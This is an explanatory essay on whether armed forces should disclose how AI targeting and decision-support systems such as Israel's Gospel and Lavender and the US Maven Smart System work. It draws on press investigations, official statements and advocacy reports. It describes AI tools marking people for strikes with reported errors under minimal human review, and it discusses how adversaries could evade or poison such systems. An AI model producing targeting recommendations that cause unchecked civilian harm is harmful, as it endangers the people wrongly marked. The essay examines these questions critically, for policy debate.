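# Should militaries publicly disclose how their AI targeting and decision-support systems work?

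## AI targeting tools and how the public came to know of them

A military AI decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or analyses targets or plans for a human who makes the formal decision. Israel has used two such systems in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, according to Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the press, marks individual people as suspected militants. The United States has the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, which combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Governments have published little about how well these tools work, and much of what outsiders know comes from soldiers who talked to journalists without permission. People disagree about whether armed forces should publish more, because information that would let outsiders check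 a system might also help an enemy evade or deceive it.

### From data to strike

In rough outline, software takes in intercepted calls, phone locations, satellite and drone images, informants' reports and captured documents, and scores people or places by how closely they resemble known militants or known military sites. Those that score high enough go onto a list of proposed targets. An analyst reviews each proposal, and a commander approves or refuses the strike.

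People choose how high a score must be before the army acts on it, and that choice has serious consequences. Suppose a system gives every adult in a city a score from 1 to 100. An army that acts only on scores above 95 gets a short list, mostly of people who closely resemble known fighters. If it runs out of targets and lowers the threshold to 80, the list grows, and the share of people on it who are not fighters usually grows too. The share of people or places wrongly marked is the error rate. It depends on the threshold and the data, so it can change overnight even if the software stays the same.

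An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it with no further human decision, whereas a decision-support system does not attack by itself. The distinction is clear in principle, but its practical importance depends on human-review time, meaning how long a person spends checking a proposal before approving it, and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If reviewers approve every proposal within seconds, the results may be close to what an autonomous weapon would have produced.

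### What a military could disclose, and to whom

People who argue about "transparency" in this field often have different information in mind. A military could disclose any of five things:

- that a system exists and what it is for;
- the rules for its use, such as what a reviewer must check and who approves a strike;
- its measured performance, above all its error rate and the human-review time;
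- its data and technical design, including what examples it learned from, what raises a score and where the cut-off lies;
- the findings of inquiries after a strike, including whether software contributed to a mistake.

Disclosure can also be either public or restricted to cleared overseers, such as legislative committees, inspectors, courts or allies. Public disclosure lets anyone read the information, including the people the army is trying to find. An army could publish its rules, show its error rates only to a parliamentary committee, and keep its cut-off score secret from both the committee and the public.

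### What Israel advertised

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) openly acknowledged having AI targeting tools. In May 2021 it fought an 11-day operation against Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, and called it the first AI war. *The AI game changer*, a Jerusalem Post feature, recounted this and described the army's plans to use AI to enlarge its "target bank", the stock of targets ready for attack. In December 2021, the IDF published *How do military data analysts assist in thwarting terror activity?* on its website, crediting "special systems" with helping analysts spot a planned rocket launch in time to stop it.

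Publicity about these tools increased once the Gaza war began. On 2 November 2023, less than four weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October, the IDF's spokesperson announced that Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". By mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military said Gospel had helped it identify fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. The IDF itself had therefore told the public that Gospel existed and what it was for, but it had offered no measurements to support the claim about casualties.

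### The reporting on Gospel and Lavender

The first detailed inside account came at the end of November 2023 from +972 Magazine, a nonprofit run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists, and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. Yuval Abraham, an investigative journalist who writes for both, has told an audience of fellow reporters that his method is to phone people. "I have a good Israeli accent, I'm not threatening, they just talk," he said, as quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

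+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* is based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, along with Palestinian testimony and official statements. The sources said that Gospel automatically recommended strikes on private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, lived. A former officer, whose phrase became the article's title, said the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality". The officer said that a person checked each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. A source who had worked in the army's targeting division said superiors judged its staff by how many targets they generated. Five sources said that each file on a home listed the number of civilians a strike would probably kill.

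The pace of the bombing fits this account. By the IDF's figures, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in the 2021 operation and 100 to 120 a day in the 2014 war. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told the Israeli outlet Ynet that the army once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine had produced 100 in one day. But the pace doesn't show how much of the increase was due to software, because the army had also widened what it was willing to hit. By its own count, half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. According to an early analysis from RUSI, a British defence think tank, it was much more likely that the machines found patterns in the data and humans still created the actual target.

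+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), published on 3 April, drew on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the current war and had first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets. They said the army's Lavender system learned the characteristics of known militants, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost every person a rating from 1 to 100. For roughly the first two weeks of the war, it was only an aid. Intelligence staff then checked by hand a random sample of several hundred of the people it had selected and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. After this check, the army approved Lavender's sweeping use. From then on, the sources said, officers were to treat a Lavender marking much like an order, and they did not have to ask why the system had made it or look at the raw intelligence.

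The most widely repeated figures from this article rest on different evidence. Four of the six sources gave the number of people marked, about 37,000. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said this was a peak and that the number depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". On days without enough targets, B. said, the army attacked at a lower threshold, and under broader definitions the output included many police officers and civil defence workers. The 20-second figure comes from B., who was describing how long he spent reviewing each junior suspect. He used the time to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks, and an estimate of civilian harm still followed. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilians to be killed for each junior operative, a limit that commanders could have set with or without AI.

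The 10 percent error figure comes from one sample, taken at the threshold the army was using that week and judged by checkers who had their own idea of who counted as Hamas. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers shared the looser definition, they would have counted some of the same people as correctly identified. Any later drop in the threshold would probably have raised the error rate. The testimony does not support multiplying 10 percent by 37,000 to get a count of 3,700 innocent people, because the sample came early, the list grew and shrank, and the army did not strike everyone on it.

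The six unnamed officers' accounts agree on the main points, and some of the officers had little reason to invent faults because they approved of what they described. B. said of the statistical approach that "it has proven itself", and another source defended accepting the margin of error for junior militants because war leaves no time to investigate each one. The magazine also obtained firmer evidence than memory, the footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the decisions.

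Each officer could describe only the desks he had seen during his months there. None could say what share of all strikes began with Lavender, or how many of the dead it had marked in error. The Guardian ran its own story at the same time, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) noted, so both reports rest on the same testimony. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the analyst who had earlier described Gospel's role as limited conceded that the Lavender reporting challenged many assumptions, but wrote that nobody could fully assess its accuracy unless the IDF gave full access to its systems.

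### The Israeli military's account

The IDF immediately rejected the story, but its response confirmed that something called Lavender existed. UPI (2024) reported that its spokesman Nadav Shoshani was publicly defending the tool four days after publication. In its written reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that what the newspaper called a system was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system to identify militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions, and that commanders weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike individually, never by category. It also said that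 a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and "outright" rejected the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It described its AI to +972 as "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination". Incrimination is the army's term for establishing that someone is a militant.

The IDF published a fuller statement on 18 June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. In it, the IDF (2024) calls two press claims "completely false": that the tools autonomously select targets, and that the army uses them to strike in breach of international law. It says Gospel fuses data from separate datasets and suggests that an analyst look into physical objects that are more likely to have a military affiliation. The analyst must then examine the basis of the suggestion, consult additional information where relevant, and decide whether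 the object is a lawful target. The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises several layers of existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says staff regularly update the database and verify its data, and that a person's inclusion cannot be the only ground for treating him as a target.

According to the statement, a standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate, binding on all intelligence officers, allows only a trained human analyst to identify targets. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding. An operational commander, who is neither the analyst nor the approving officer, then decides whether to strike after receiving operational, legal and humanitarian advice. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are", and the IDF holds that both make analysts better informed and less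 prone to error.

Much of the IDF's account could be compatible with the officers' testimony, because the IDF was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did, and armies under pressure do depart from their procedures. But the two accounts contradict each other on some points. The officers said that the army itself had authorised the wholesale adoption of Lavender's output, which would have been a change in the rules rather than a breach of them. They also described a score for the likelihood that a person is a militant, which the IDF says it does not compute. That denial is hard to reconcile with the Tel Aviv lecture, unless the IDF means something narrow by "AI system" or "predict". The IDF's emphasis in describing Gospel also changed. In November 2023 the spokesperson praised automatic tools for producing targets fast, whereas the IDF now insists that the tools cannot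 "select or generate targets on their own". The words "on their own" make the two statements compatible, but the statements give rather different impressions of the tools.

Of the five kinds of information, the IDF's account covers the existence and purpose of both tools and a summary of the rules. It lists broad categories of data, such as satellite images, intercepts and human sources. Even after the 2026 update, it includes no error rate or review time, so readers cannot check the officers' figures of 10 percent and 20 seconds against official ones.

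### What later investigations added

The Washington Post published the next large investigation in December 2024. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), which the NZ Herald reprinted in full, draws on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and on documents the Post obtained. Many of the interviewees were anonymous, one soldier because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any of the anonymous interviewees had already talked to +972.

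Three people told the Post that Lavender scores people by their likelihood of belonging to a militant group. Another said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Both points support the magazine's reporting, but the Post describes a more gradual weakening of the checks. Before the war, two people said, a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of corroborating human-derived intelligence; at the outset of the war the army cut this to one. In some cases, according to a soldier, poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people with no corroboration at all. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. This range does not contradict B.'s figure of 20 seconds, which was for a single check on junior suspects, but it is a good reason not to treat 20 seconds as typical of the whole army.

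The Post also reported that senior commanders received target reports that did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but one former senior official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew which findings came from an algorithm. Traceability, meaning records that let someone reconstruct afterwards how a system was used, seems to have been weak at the level where an overseer would most naturally ask. An internal audit had also found that some Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang.

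One soldier described how his unit estimated the danger to civilians in a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, took that as the number of people in the district, and divided it by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, a building showed green and could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed people whose phones were switched off and children who had none. Human Rights Watch (2024) had already questioned the military's use of cell-tower data to monitor evacuation, relying partly on material the military had put online, apparently by mistake.

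The IDF told the Post that claims its AI endangers lives were "off the mark". It said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage", but it gave no figures that would let anyone test this.

In February 2025, the Associated Press article *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reported, based on internal company data, that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the October attack. Soldiers used it to transcribe, translate and search intercepted communications, which they could then cross-check with the army's own targeting systems. A general translation model that feeds this process is therefore also a kind of targeting tool. One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes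 based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says that an Arabic speaker must review such material.

The Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, the longer version of the same investigation, drew on six current and former members of the Israeli army. An officer who had used Lavender described a ranking from 0 to 100, which makes the score one of the better-attested facts about the system. An officer recalled that the system had once misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer who spoke under his own name, said that reviewing and approving a single airstrike used to take up to 20 people a day or more, but the military was now approving hundreds a week. In a statement to the AP, the IDF said the tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy".

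The AP reporters also tried to find out how the targeting process had led to one deadly airstrike. In November 2023 an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon hit a car and killed three girls, aged 10, 12 and 14, and their grandmother. The next day the military released video of the strike in a package about its strikes on some 450 Hamas targets. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that AI had helped to pinpoint all targets in the past three years, and that in this case it had probably pinpointed a residence, after which humans decided to strike a car that had left it. He said the error could have occurred at any point. A second source confirmed that the strike was a mistake. The military said that officials had examined the incident and expressed "sorrow for the outcome". It denied that AI systems were in use during the strike itself, and refused to say whether AI had helped to select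 the target or whether it had been wrong.

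## The case for telling the public

Advocates of disclosure object to refusals like the Israeli military's over the strike in Lebanon. They argue that victims need to know what went wrong, citizens need to judge what their armed forces do, and outsiders can find mistakes that the military has missed.

### Remedy for the people harmed

Anyone who wants compensation, a prosecution or just an explanation has to find out what went wrong. When a decision passes through intercepted calls, translation software, a ranking and a commander, the fault could lie at any of these points. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, presents this as a matter of rights. It argues that states owe victims remedy and redress, and cannot meet that obligation without transparency about the technology and its use.

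The argument applies best to the findings of an inquiry into a particular strike. A state is responsible for its forces' unlawful attacks whatever tools they used, so a family suing it need not prove that an algorithm failed. Knowing about the software matters more for establishing an individual's guilt or a supplier's liability, or for preventing the same error from killing someone else. Disclosure wouldn't guarantee a remedy, because courts often decline to hear claims about combat. When they do hear them, a judge could read the technical evidence in private. But a family can ask a judge to examine the software only if it knows that software was involved, which it has to learn from the army.

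### Judgement by citizens

When a country carries out strikes, its soldiers kill in its citizens' name and at their expense. In *The Business of Military AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) make the democratic case for disclosure in the United States. They say officials often hide even basic facts from Congress and the public, such as which types of AI system the Pentagon is adopting, how safe and effective they are, and whether their use complies with the laws of war. The military keeps its AI inventories secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. It plans to raise spending on the Maven Smart System to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times what it originally budgeted in 2024.

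Voters hear about these systems mostly from officials who want more of them. In the US-led campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, senior officials gave AI-enabled targeting much of the credit for the speed and scale of the strikes. Human Rights Watch also cites Defense Department figures that showed a surge in the use of Maven. Citizens can learn from such figures how much soldiers rely on a program, but not how often its proposals are wrong.

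One could reply that citizens elect representatives to learn secrets on their behalf. But Toh and Ayoub say that Congress lacks the basic facts too, and they doubt whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary products. If they are right, the most direct fix would be to give Congress and the Pentagon better information in confidence. To choose between policies, voters need to know what the systems are for, what rules govern them and roughly how well they work, so the democratic argument mainly requires publishing those facts and doesn't require publishing a cut-off score.

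### Faults that outsiders could find

People without a security clearance could see from a description of the method why counting phones would miss some of the civilians left in a district of Gaza. Human Rights Watch questioned the use of cell-tower data three months before a soldier described the method to the Washington Post.

Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and so end up testing it on the battlefield. Engineers can't easily use formal verification on systems that work with probabilities, so they rely on simulations and field trials, which give only a partial picture. Data from one war may also be a poor guide to how a system will perform in another. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank IAPS, attributes the lack of outside attention to policymakers wrongly presuming that such systems leave human judgement intact because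 a person still makes the final decision.

Publishing a single performance figure would not solve this. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) writes that armed forces frequently cite national security to withhold details of their systems, including the training data, which makes attempts to monitor them futile. She also warns that any success rate a military advertises could be deceptive, because some systems keep learning from changing data, so their accuracy changes. Lavender's reported 10 percent error rate has a similar weakness because it came from a single early sample.

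Outsiders also have limits. A statistician can criticise a method of counting phones but usually can't establish whether a particular man belonged to Hamas. Testers with clearance could do both, which is a good argument for independent examination but not for publication. In the United States, though, insiders are best placed to do this work, and Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its agency-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and to assess the risk to civilians.

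### Which kinds of opacity publication could cure

Human Rights Watch lists five reasons why people may be unable to understand how a system produced its output:

- technical: the system leaves no human-readable evidence of its reasoning;
- data-based: the user has no information about what went into it;
- interacting components: the output depends on how sensors, classifiers and interfaces work in combination;
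- institutional: classification rules or trade secrets keep the information back;
- procedural: documentation, time, training or any process for checking is missing.

Publication would directly remove only institutional opacity, which results from a decision to withhold information. It could also greatly reduce opacity about data. An army could publish the categories of information it collects and the definition of "militant" it used when labelling examples. If Israel had done so, outsiders could have objected to the reported inclusion of Internal Security Ministry employees in Lavender's training data.

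A system is technically opaque when it lacks explainability, meaning that it is hard for a person to understand why it gave a particular output. An army cannot publish reasons that its own engineers are unable to extract. It could disclose that they are unable to, which might affect what the public lets it use the system for. Descriptions of the separate components also wouldn't show how they fail together. For example, a mistranslated phone call might raise a man's score in a ranking program that is working as designed, and only a test of the components together would catch the error.

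Procedural opacity limits disclosure because armies can't release logs they didn't keep. A duty to publish might still push them to keep better records, which would improve traceability. But Human Rights Watch's main concern in this list is with the people operating the systems, and a detailed public description doesn't help an analyst who has 20 seconds to review a target.

### What the campaigners ask for

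Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 civil society organisations. In June 2026, the two jointly called on states for an immediate moratorium on armed forces using AI of any kind, including generative models, as "the basis for targeting decisions". They also called for "immediate transparency on the role of AI in militaries' use of force" and on its impacts on civilians and their rights.

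The moratorium would stay in place until states met several conditions. They would have to exclude unreliable data and data gathered in breach of human rights. They would have to keep systems under meaningful human control, at a speed and scale users can mentally cope with, and make sure life-and-death decisions were deliberate and informed. All systems would need to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states would have to be transparent about how they used the systems and what impacts the systems had.

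This programme goes further than disclosure, since full openness about a targeting system would not be enough to permit its use. The joint call is also vague about what to disclose, and does not specify error rates, review times or thresholds. "Role" and "impacts" most naturally cover what a system is for and whom its use has harmed. Human Rights Watch separately asks states to set out in their doctrine how they will maintain the standard of civilian protection, and to develop common practices for auditing, reporting and review after strikes. It leaves open whether the public would see the results.

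The moratorium's scope is also open to dispute. The IDF says that neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for a target, so it could claim that AI is not "the basis" of its current targeting. The campaigners would presumably answer that AI is the basis in practice if reviewers accept nearly all its recommendations. That disagreement would be hard to settle without figures on approvals and review time.

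Privacy International, a British charity, took a similar position at the same UN talks but was more specific about data. Its *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) calls for a moratorium on AI for the use of force, explicitly including decision support. The charity wants states to be transparent about their military use of AI and other data-driven technologies, and about what they have done to reduce the risks to human rights. It rejects "national security" as a blanket justification for avoiding regulation. It also says companies should set out which categories of personal data may be processed in a military context, on what legal basis, and with what safeguards and oversight.

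Amnesty International, a member of Stop Killer Robots, made its most detailed request about disclosure in the Toronto Declaration, which it launched with the digital rights group Access Now in 2018. The declaration says that governments should publicly disclose where they use machine learning, explain clearly how the systems reach decisions, and avoid black-box systems in high-risk settings. It goes further than the 2026 joint call by asking governments to explain how a system works as well as what it is for. But the declaration is about discrimination in machine learning generally, and does not work out what an army could publish during a war.

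### The United Nations and the Red Cross

UN bodies have asked for less. In April 2024, less than two weeks after the Lavender allegations appeared, a group of UN special rapporteurs and other independent experts said that such use of AI, if proven, would help explain the scale of death and destruction of homes in Gaza. The statement added political weight to the allegations but no new evidence about the software. In 2025 Francesca Albanese, the special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory, named the suppliers Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and Alphabet, Google's parent company, in a report on businesses she accused of supporting Israel's conduct.

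*Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres (A/80/78), summarises what governments told him. Several worried about the transparency and explainability of "black box" systems, and states named transparency as one principle for governing them. Some also thought AI could make it easier to investigate civilian casualties. The report's annexes contain replies from 31 member states, including Israel, but none from the United States.

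In his own conclusions, Guterres encouraged states to consider "transparency and confidence-building measures", especially through regional organisations, but he did not call on armed forces to publish how their targeting systems perform. In arms control, these measures usually involve governments telling one another about their forces so that they are less likely to misread each other's intentions. Such measures can be entirely confidential. Guterres also wrote that reported uses of AI in current conflicts raised concerns about human control, and he recommended a dedicated UN process on the subject.

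The General Assembly took up part of his recommendation in resolution 80/58, which it adopted on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. In the Assembly's disarmament committee in November, the five votes against had come from Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Klare (2025) recounts in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation feared a first step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", although it had supported a similar resolution in 2024. These governments opposed a modest mandate. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it as three days of informal exchanges, open to academics, companies and campaigners as well as states, followed by a factual summary for the committee.

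The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Speakers discussed the Maven Smart System and its use against Iran, but the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus on what to do, though most agreed that further talks would be useful. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could develop into a single permanent forum, but expect the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. So far, the process has given armies no new reason to publish anything.

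The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promotes the law of armed conflict, focuses almost entirely on users in its position on decision-support systems. It says that humans must make the legal judgements in an attack, that AI should support these judgements without replacing them, and that users need enough time, training and understanding of a system's limits to question what it produces. An army could meet all of these conditions without telling the public how its systems work, so the ICRC's position should not be counted as support for publication.

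The ICRC has long encouraged states to share their experience of legal review procedures, which check whether a new weapon or method of warfare is lawful. Sharing is voluntary, and states can keep their findings about any particular system confidential. This caution is consistent with the ICRC's usual practice of raising suspected violations privately with the warring parties. Viveros Álvarez's complaint about undisclosed systems appeared on the ICRC's law and policy blog, but she wrote it as a guest.

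### Who gains from opacity

Some critics think the secrecy persists because it is useful to the people who use and sell these systems. The scholar Anthony Downey titled a 2025 article on automated killing *The Alibi of AI*. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, has made this argument about commercial models. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by its researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, with Meredith Whittaker, argued that models trained on personal data were spreading into military surveillance and targeting while public debate concentrated on hypothetical dangers such as AI-designed bioweapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, has argued that talk of precision hides the question of how an army decides who is an enemy. Soldiers can hit exactly the person they aimed at and still have chosen the wrong person.

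Secrecy would benefit a military by making it hard to establish who is responsible. Viveros Álvarez says that armed forces often excuse civilian deaths by saying they believed a system was reliable, a belief that outsiders cannot test if the system's record is secret. Secrecy also protects sellers, because outsiders cannot compare their claims about speed and accuracy with results. Toh and Ayoub add that industry leaders have gained influence over how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees technologies in which they have a financial stake.

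The best reply is that benefiting from something does not prove that the benefit was the motive. Armies kept their target lists secret long before they had AI, and an officer's hunch can be at least as opaque as a model's score. Software can record every input, output and approval, so some governments expect it to make investigations easier. A company whose product made fewer mistakes would also have a commercial reason to publish the comparison.

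This reply refutes the claim that militaries keep these systems secret in order to avoid blame, or at least leaves it unproven. But secrecy may still help them avoid blame. Good internal records help an outside investigator only if someone can compel the military to produce them, and so far militaries have chosen what to release. Israel announced how fast it produces targets, and the United States announced how much Maven's use has grown. One would expect an institution to choose figures like these when it wants to present a system well.

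### Technology workers and their employers

Companies that supply the software know things that voters and campaigners don't, and their employees have sometimes forced the disclosure of that information. Google was one of several companies working on Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot programme launched in 2017 to find people and objects in drone and satellite footage. The press revealed Google's role in March 2018, and several thousand employees then signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. Google replied that its technology flagged images for human review and was only for non-offensive uses. Reporters also obtained internal emails in which executives discussed a much larger business to come.

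In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles for its future work on AI. The public had learned who was involved and what the software was for, but not how accurate it was. Google's departure removed a group of employees willing to object to the programme. The programme continued and led to the Maven Smart System. According to Toh and Ayoub, the military has used Maven's tools to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine.

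Companies that supply militaries may also be unable to see how their technology is used. After the Associated Press reported on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology, and the company's own staff protested, Microsoft commissioned a review. In May 2025 it confirmed that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

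In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a second review only after this leak. In September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some services to a unit of the ministry. Because it reviewed its own business records and did not read the customer's content, it could say that the ministry used storage and AI services but not whether a stored call had ever led to a strike. A supplier's assurance that it has seen no evidence of harm is worth little when its contract stops it from looking.

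In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, made more details public. The Pentagon had certified Claude for use on its classified systems. Press reports said that US forces used it in the attack on Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro, but Anthropic declined to say whether Claude was used in any specific operation. According to Toh and Ayoub, the dispute was over whether the company could restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for operating autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the government's uses of the model.

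US forces then reportedly relied on Maven, with Claude built into it, to identify priority targets in Iran and help select munitions. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon published how often the model's suggestions were wrong or how staff checked them. Anthropic's two restrictions would not have prevented this use, because neither covered decision-support systems.

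## The case for secrecy and what governments mean by transparency

An enemy can read whatever an army publishes and change its behaviour the next day, so armed forces have reasons to withhold such figures that are unrelated to avoiding blame. Western governments accept this argument and also say they favour transparency, by which they mostly mean that their own personnel should understand the software.

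### Evading and deceiving a system

Some of the habits that Lavender reportedly associates with militants may already be public. According to +972 Magazine, the commander of Unit 8200 gave examples of such signals in a 2021 book he wrote under his initials: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. A militant who knows this can leave the group and stop changing phones. He could also pass his phone to a neighbour, who would then look suspicious, or leave several fighters' phones in an empty building to attract a strike.

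Evasion can also increase the danger to civilians. Suppose an army has a list of 1,000 people, 900 of them fighters and 100 civilians, so the error rate is 10 percent. It publishes the signals it uses, and half the fighters change their habits and drop off the list. The same 100 civilians are now among 550 names, so the error rate is 18 percent. If a commander lowers the threshold for inclusion to get back to 1,000 names, the error rate will probably rise further. A family that shares one phone and has fled its home four times can't easily stop looking unusual, even if it reads the document.

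This is a strong reason to keep the signals, the cut-off score and some of the rules secret. An enemy who knew that commanders would accept 15 civilian deaths for a junior fighter could house each fighter among 16 civilians, and one who knew that approval took three hours could move his men every two hours. But he would gain almost nothing from learning that a system exists, that two officers must approve each target, what the system's overall error rate was last year, or that an inquiry traced one bad strike to a mistranslation.

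### Exposing weak points

A detailed breakdown of performance would help an enemy much more than an average would. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that AI models tend to fail in settings unlike those they were trained on. A model trained to spot flooded buildings in images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany, and a tool trained to judge the mood of social media posts in one dialect of Arabic may misread posts in another. If an army published its results by terrain or dialect, an enemy could use them to choose where to fight and which dialect to communicate in.

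In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO predicted that hostile states and groups would "seek to exploit defects or limitations" in its members' systems. Regularly publishing error rates would make this easier by giving the enemy feedback. Enemy forces could put dummy rocket launchers in a field, wait for the next month's error rate and find out whether the dummies had fooled anyone. If they also knew that reviewers spent only seconds on each target, they would know that a crude dummy might be enough.

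The danger comes mainly from figures that are recent or broken down in detail. An annual average, published late, would give away much less. It might also be less useful to the public, because troops could be using different software by the time it came out. The Pentagon now wants to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The argument does not justify hiding a system's existence or purpose. It would justify withholding an inquiry's findings only where they revealed a fault the army had not yet fixed.

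### Losing sources and suppliers' secrets

If an army reveals that it scores people on calls made over a particular network, its enemy learns that the army can listen to that network. The army may then lose the source for every purpose, including warnings of attacks on its own civilians. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, adds that openness about how a system works could show hostile actors how to poison its data by planting false records, so that the system learns false patterns. These are good reasons to keep data and technical design from the public, and perhaps to black out parts of an inquiry's report, though an army can admit that a mistranslation led to a strike without publishing the intercepted call.

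Suppliers also have secrets to protect. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO links protecting intellectual property with stopping adversaries from exploiting its members' technology. A rival who obtained a model's code could copy it or search it for flaws, so both the company and the army want to keep it secret. Their interests differ on performance, because a company may want to hide a poor error rate from the army. The army's security does not justify withholding that information from it.

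### Rivals who publish nothing

A state that publishes alone also helps its rivals. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, cites a Brookings Institution judgement that nobody outside China can assess with high confidence how mature its military AI is. If the United States published its test results and China did not, Chinese engineers would learn which approaches fail without having to try them, and American planners would learn nothing in return.

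British ministers made a related argument about international rules in the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), warning that adversaries would use legal instruments and international pressure to hold back legitimate research while continuing their own unsafe work. Publication could similarly put the more open side at a disadvantage. An army that admits to an error rate of 10 percent will face hostile headlines that an army with an undisclosed rate of 40 percent may avoid.

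The point about copying is a reason to keep technical design and detailed test results secret. It hardly applies to rules, since a rival gains little from reading another army's approval procedure. The point about headlines is harder to limit, because it could justify hiding anything embarrassing, especially the findings of inquiries. NATO's 2021 strategy warns that hostile actors may use disinformation to create public distrust of military AI, and proposes to counter them with "strategic communications, where appropriate". Militaries could also counter them by publishing evidence that the systems work.

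### American and NATO commitments

Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, in which a military's own operators understand how a system works, from external transparency, in which others also get information about it. Nearly all the transparency that the United States and NATO have promised is internal.

The Pentagon never hid the existence of Project Maven. The 2017 order that set up its unit, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, was unclassified, but the public learned of Google's part only from a leak, which set off a protest by Google's workers. In 2023 much of the programme passed to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images. Palantir meanwhile developed the original drone-footage software into the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system gained Anthropic's Claude in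 late 2024, and that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

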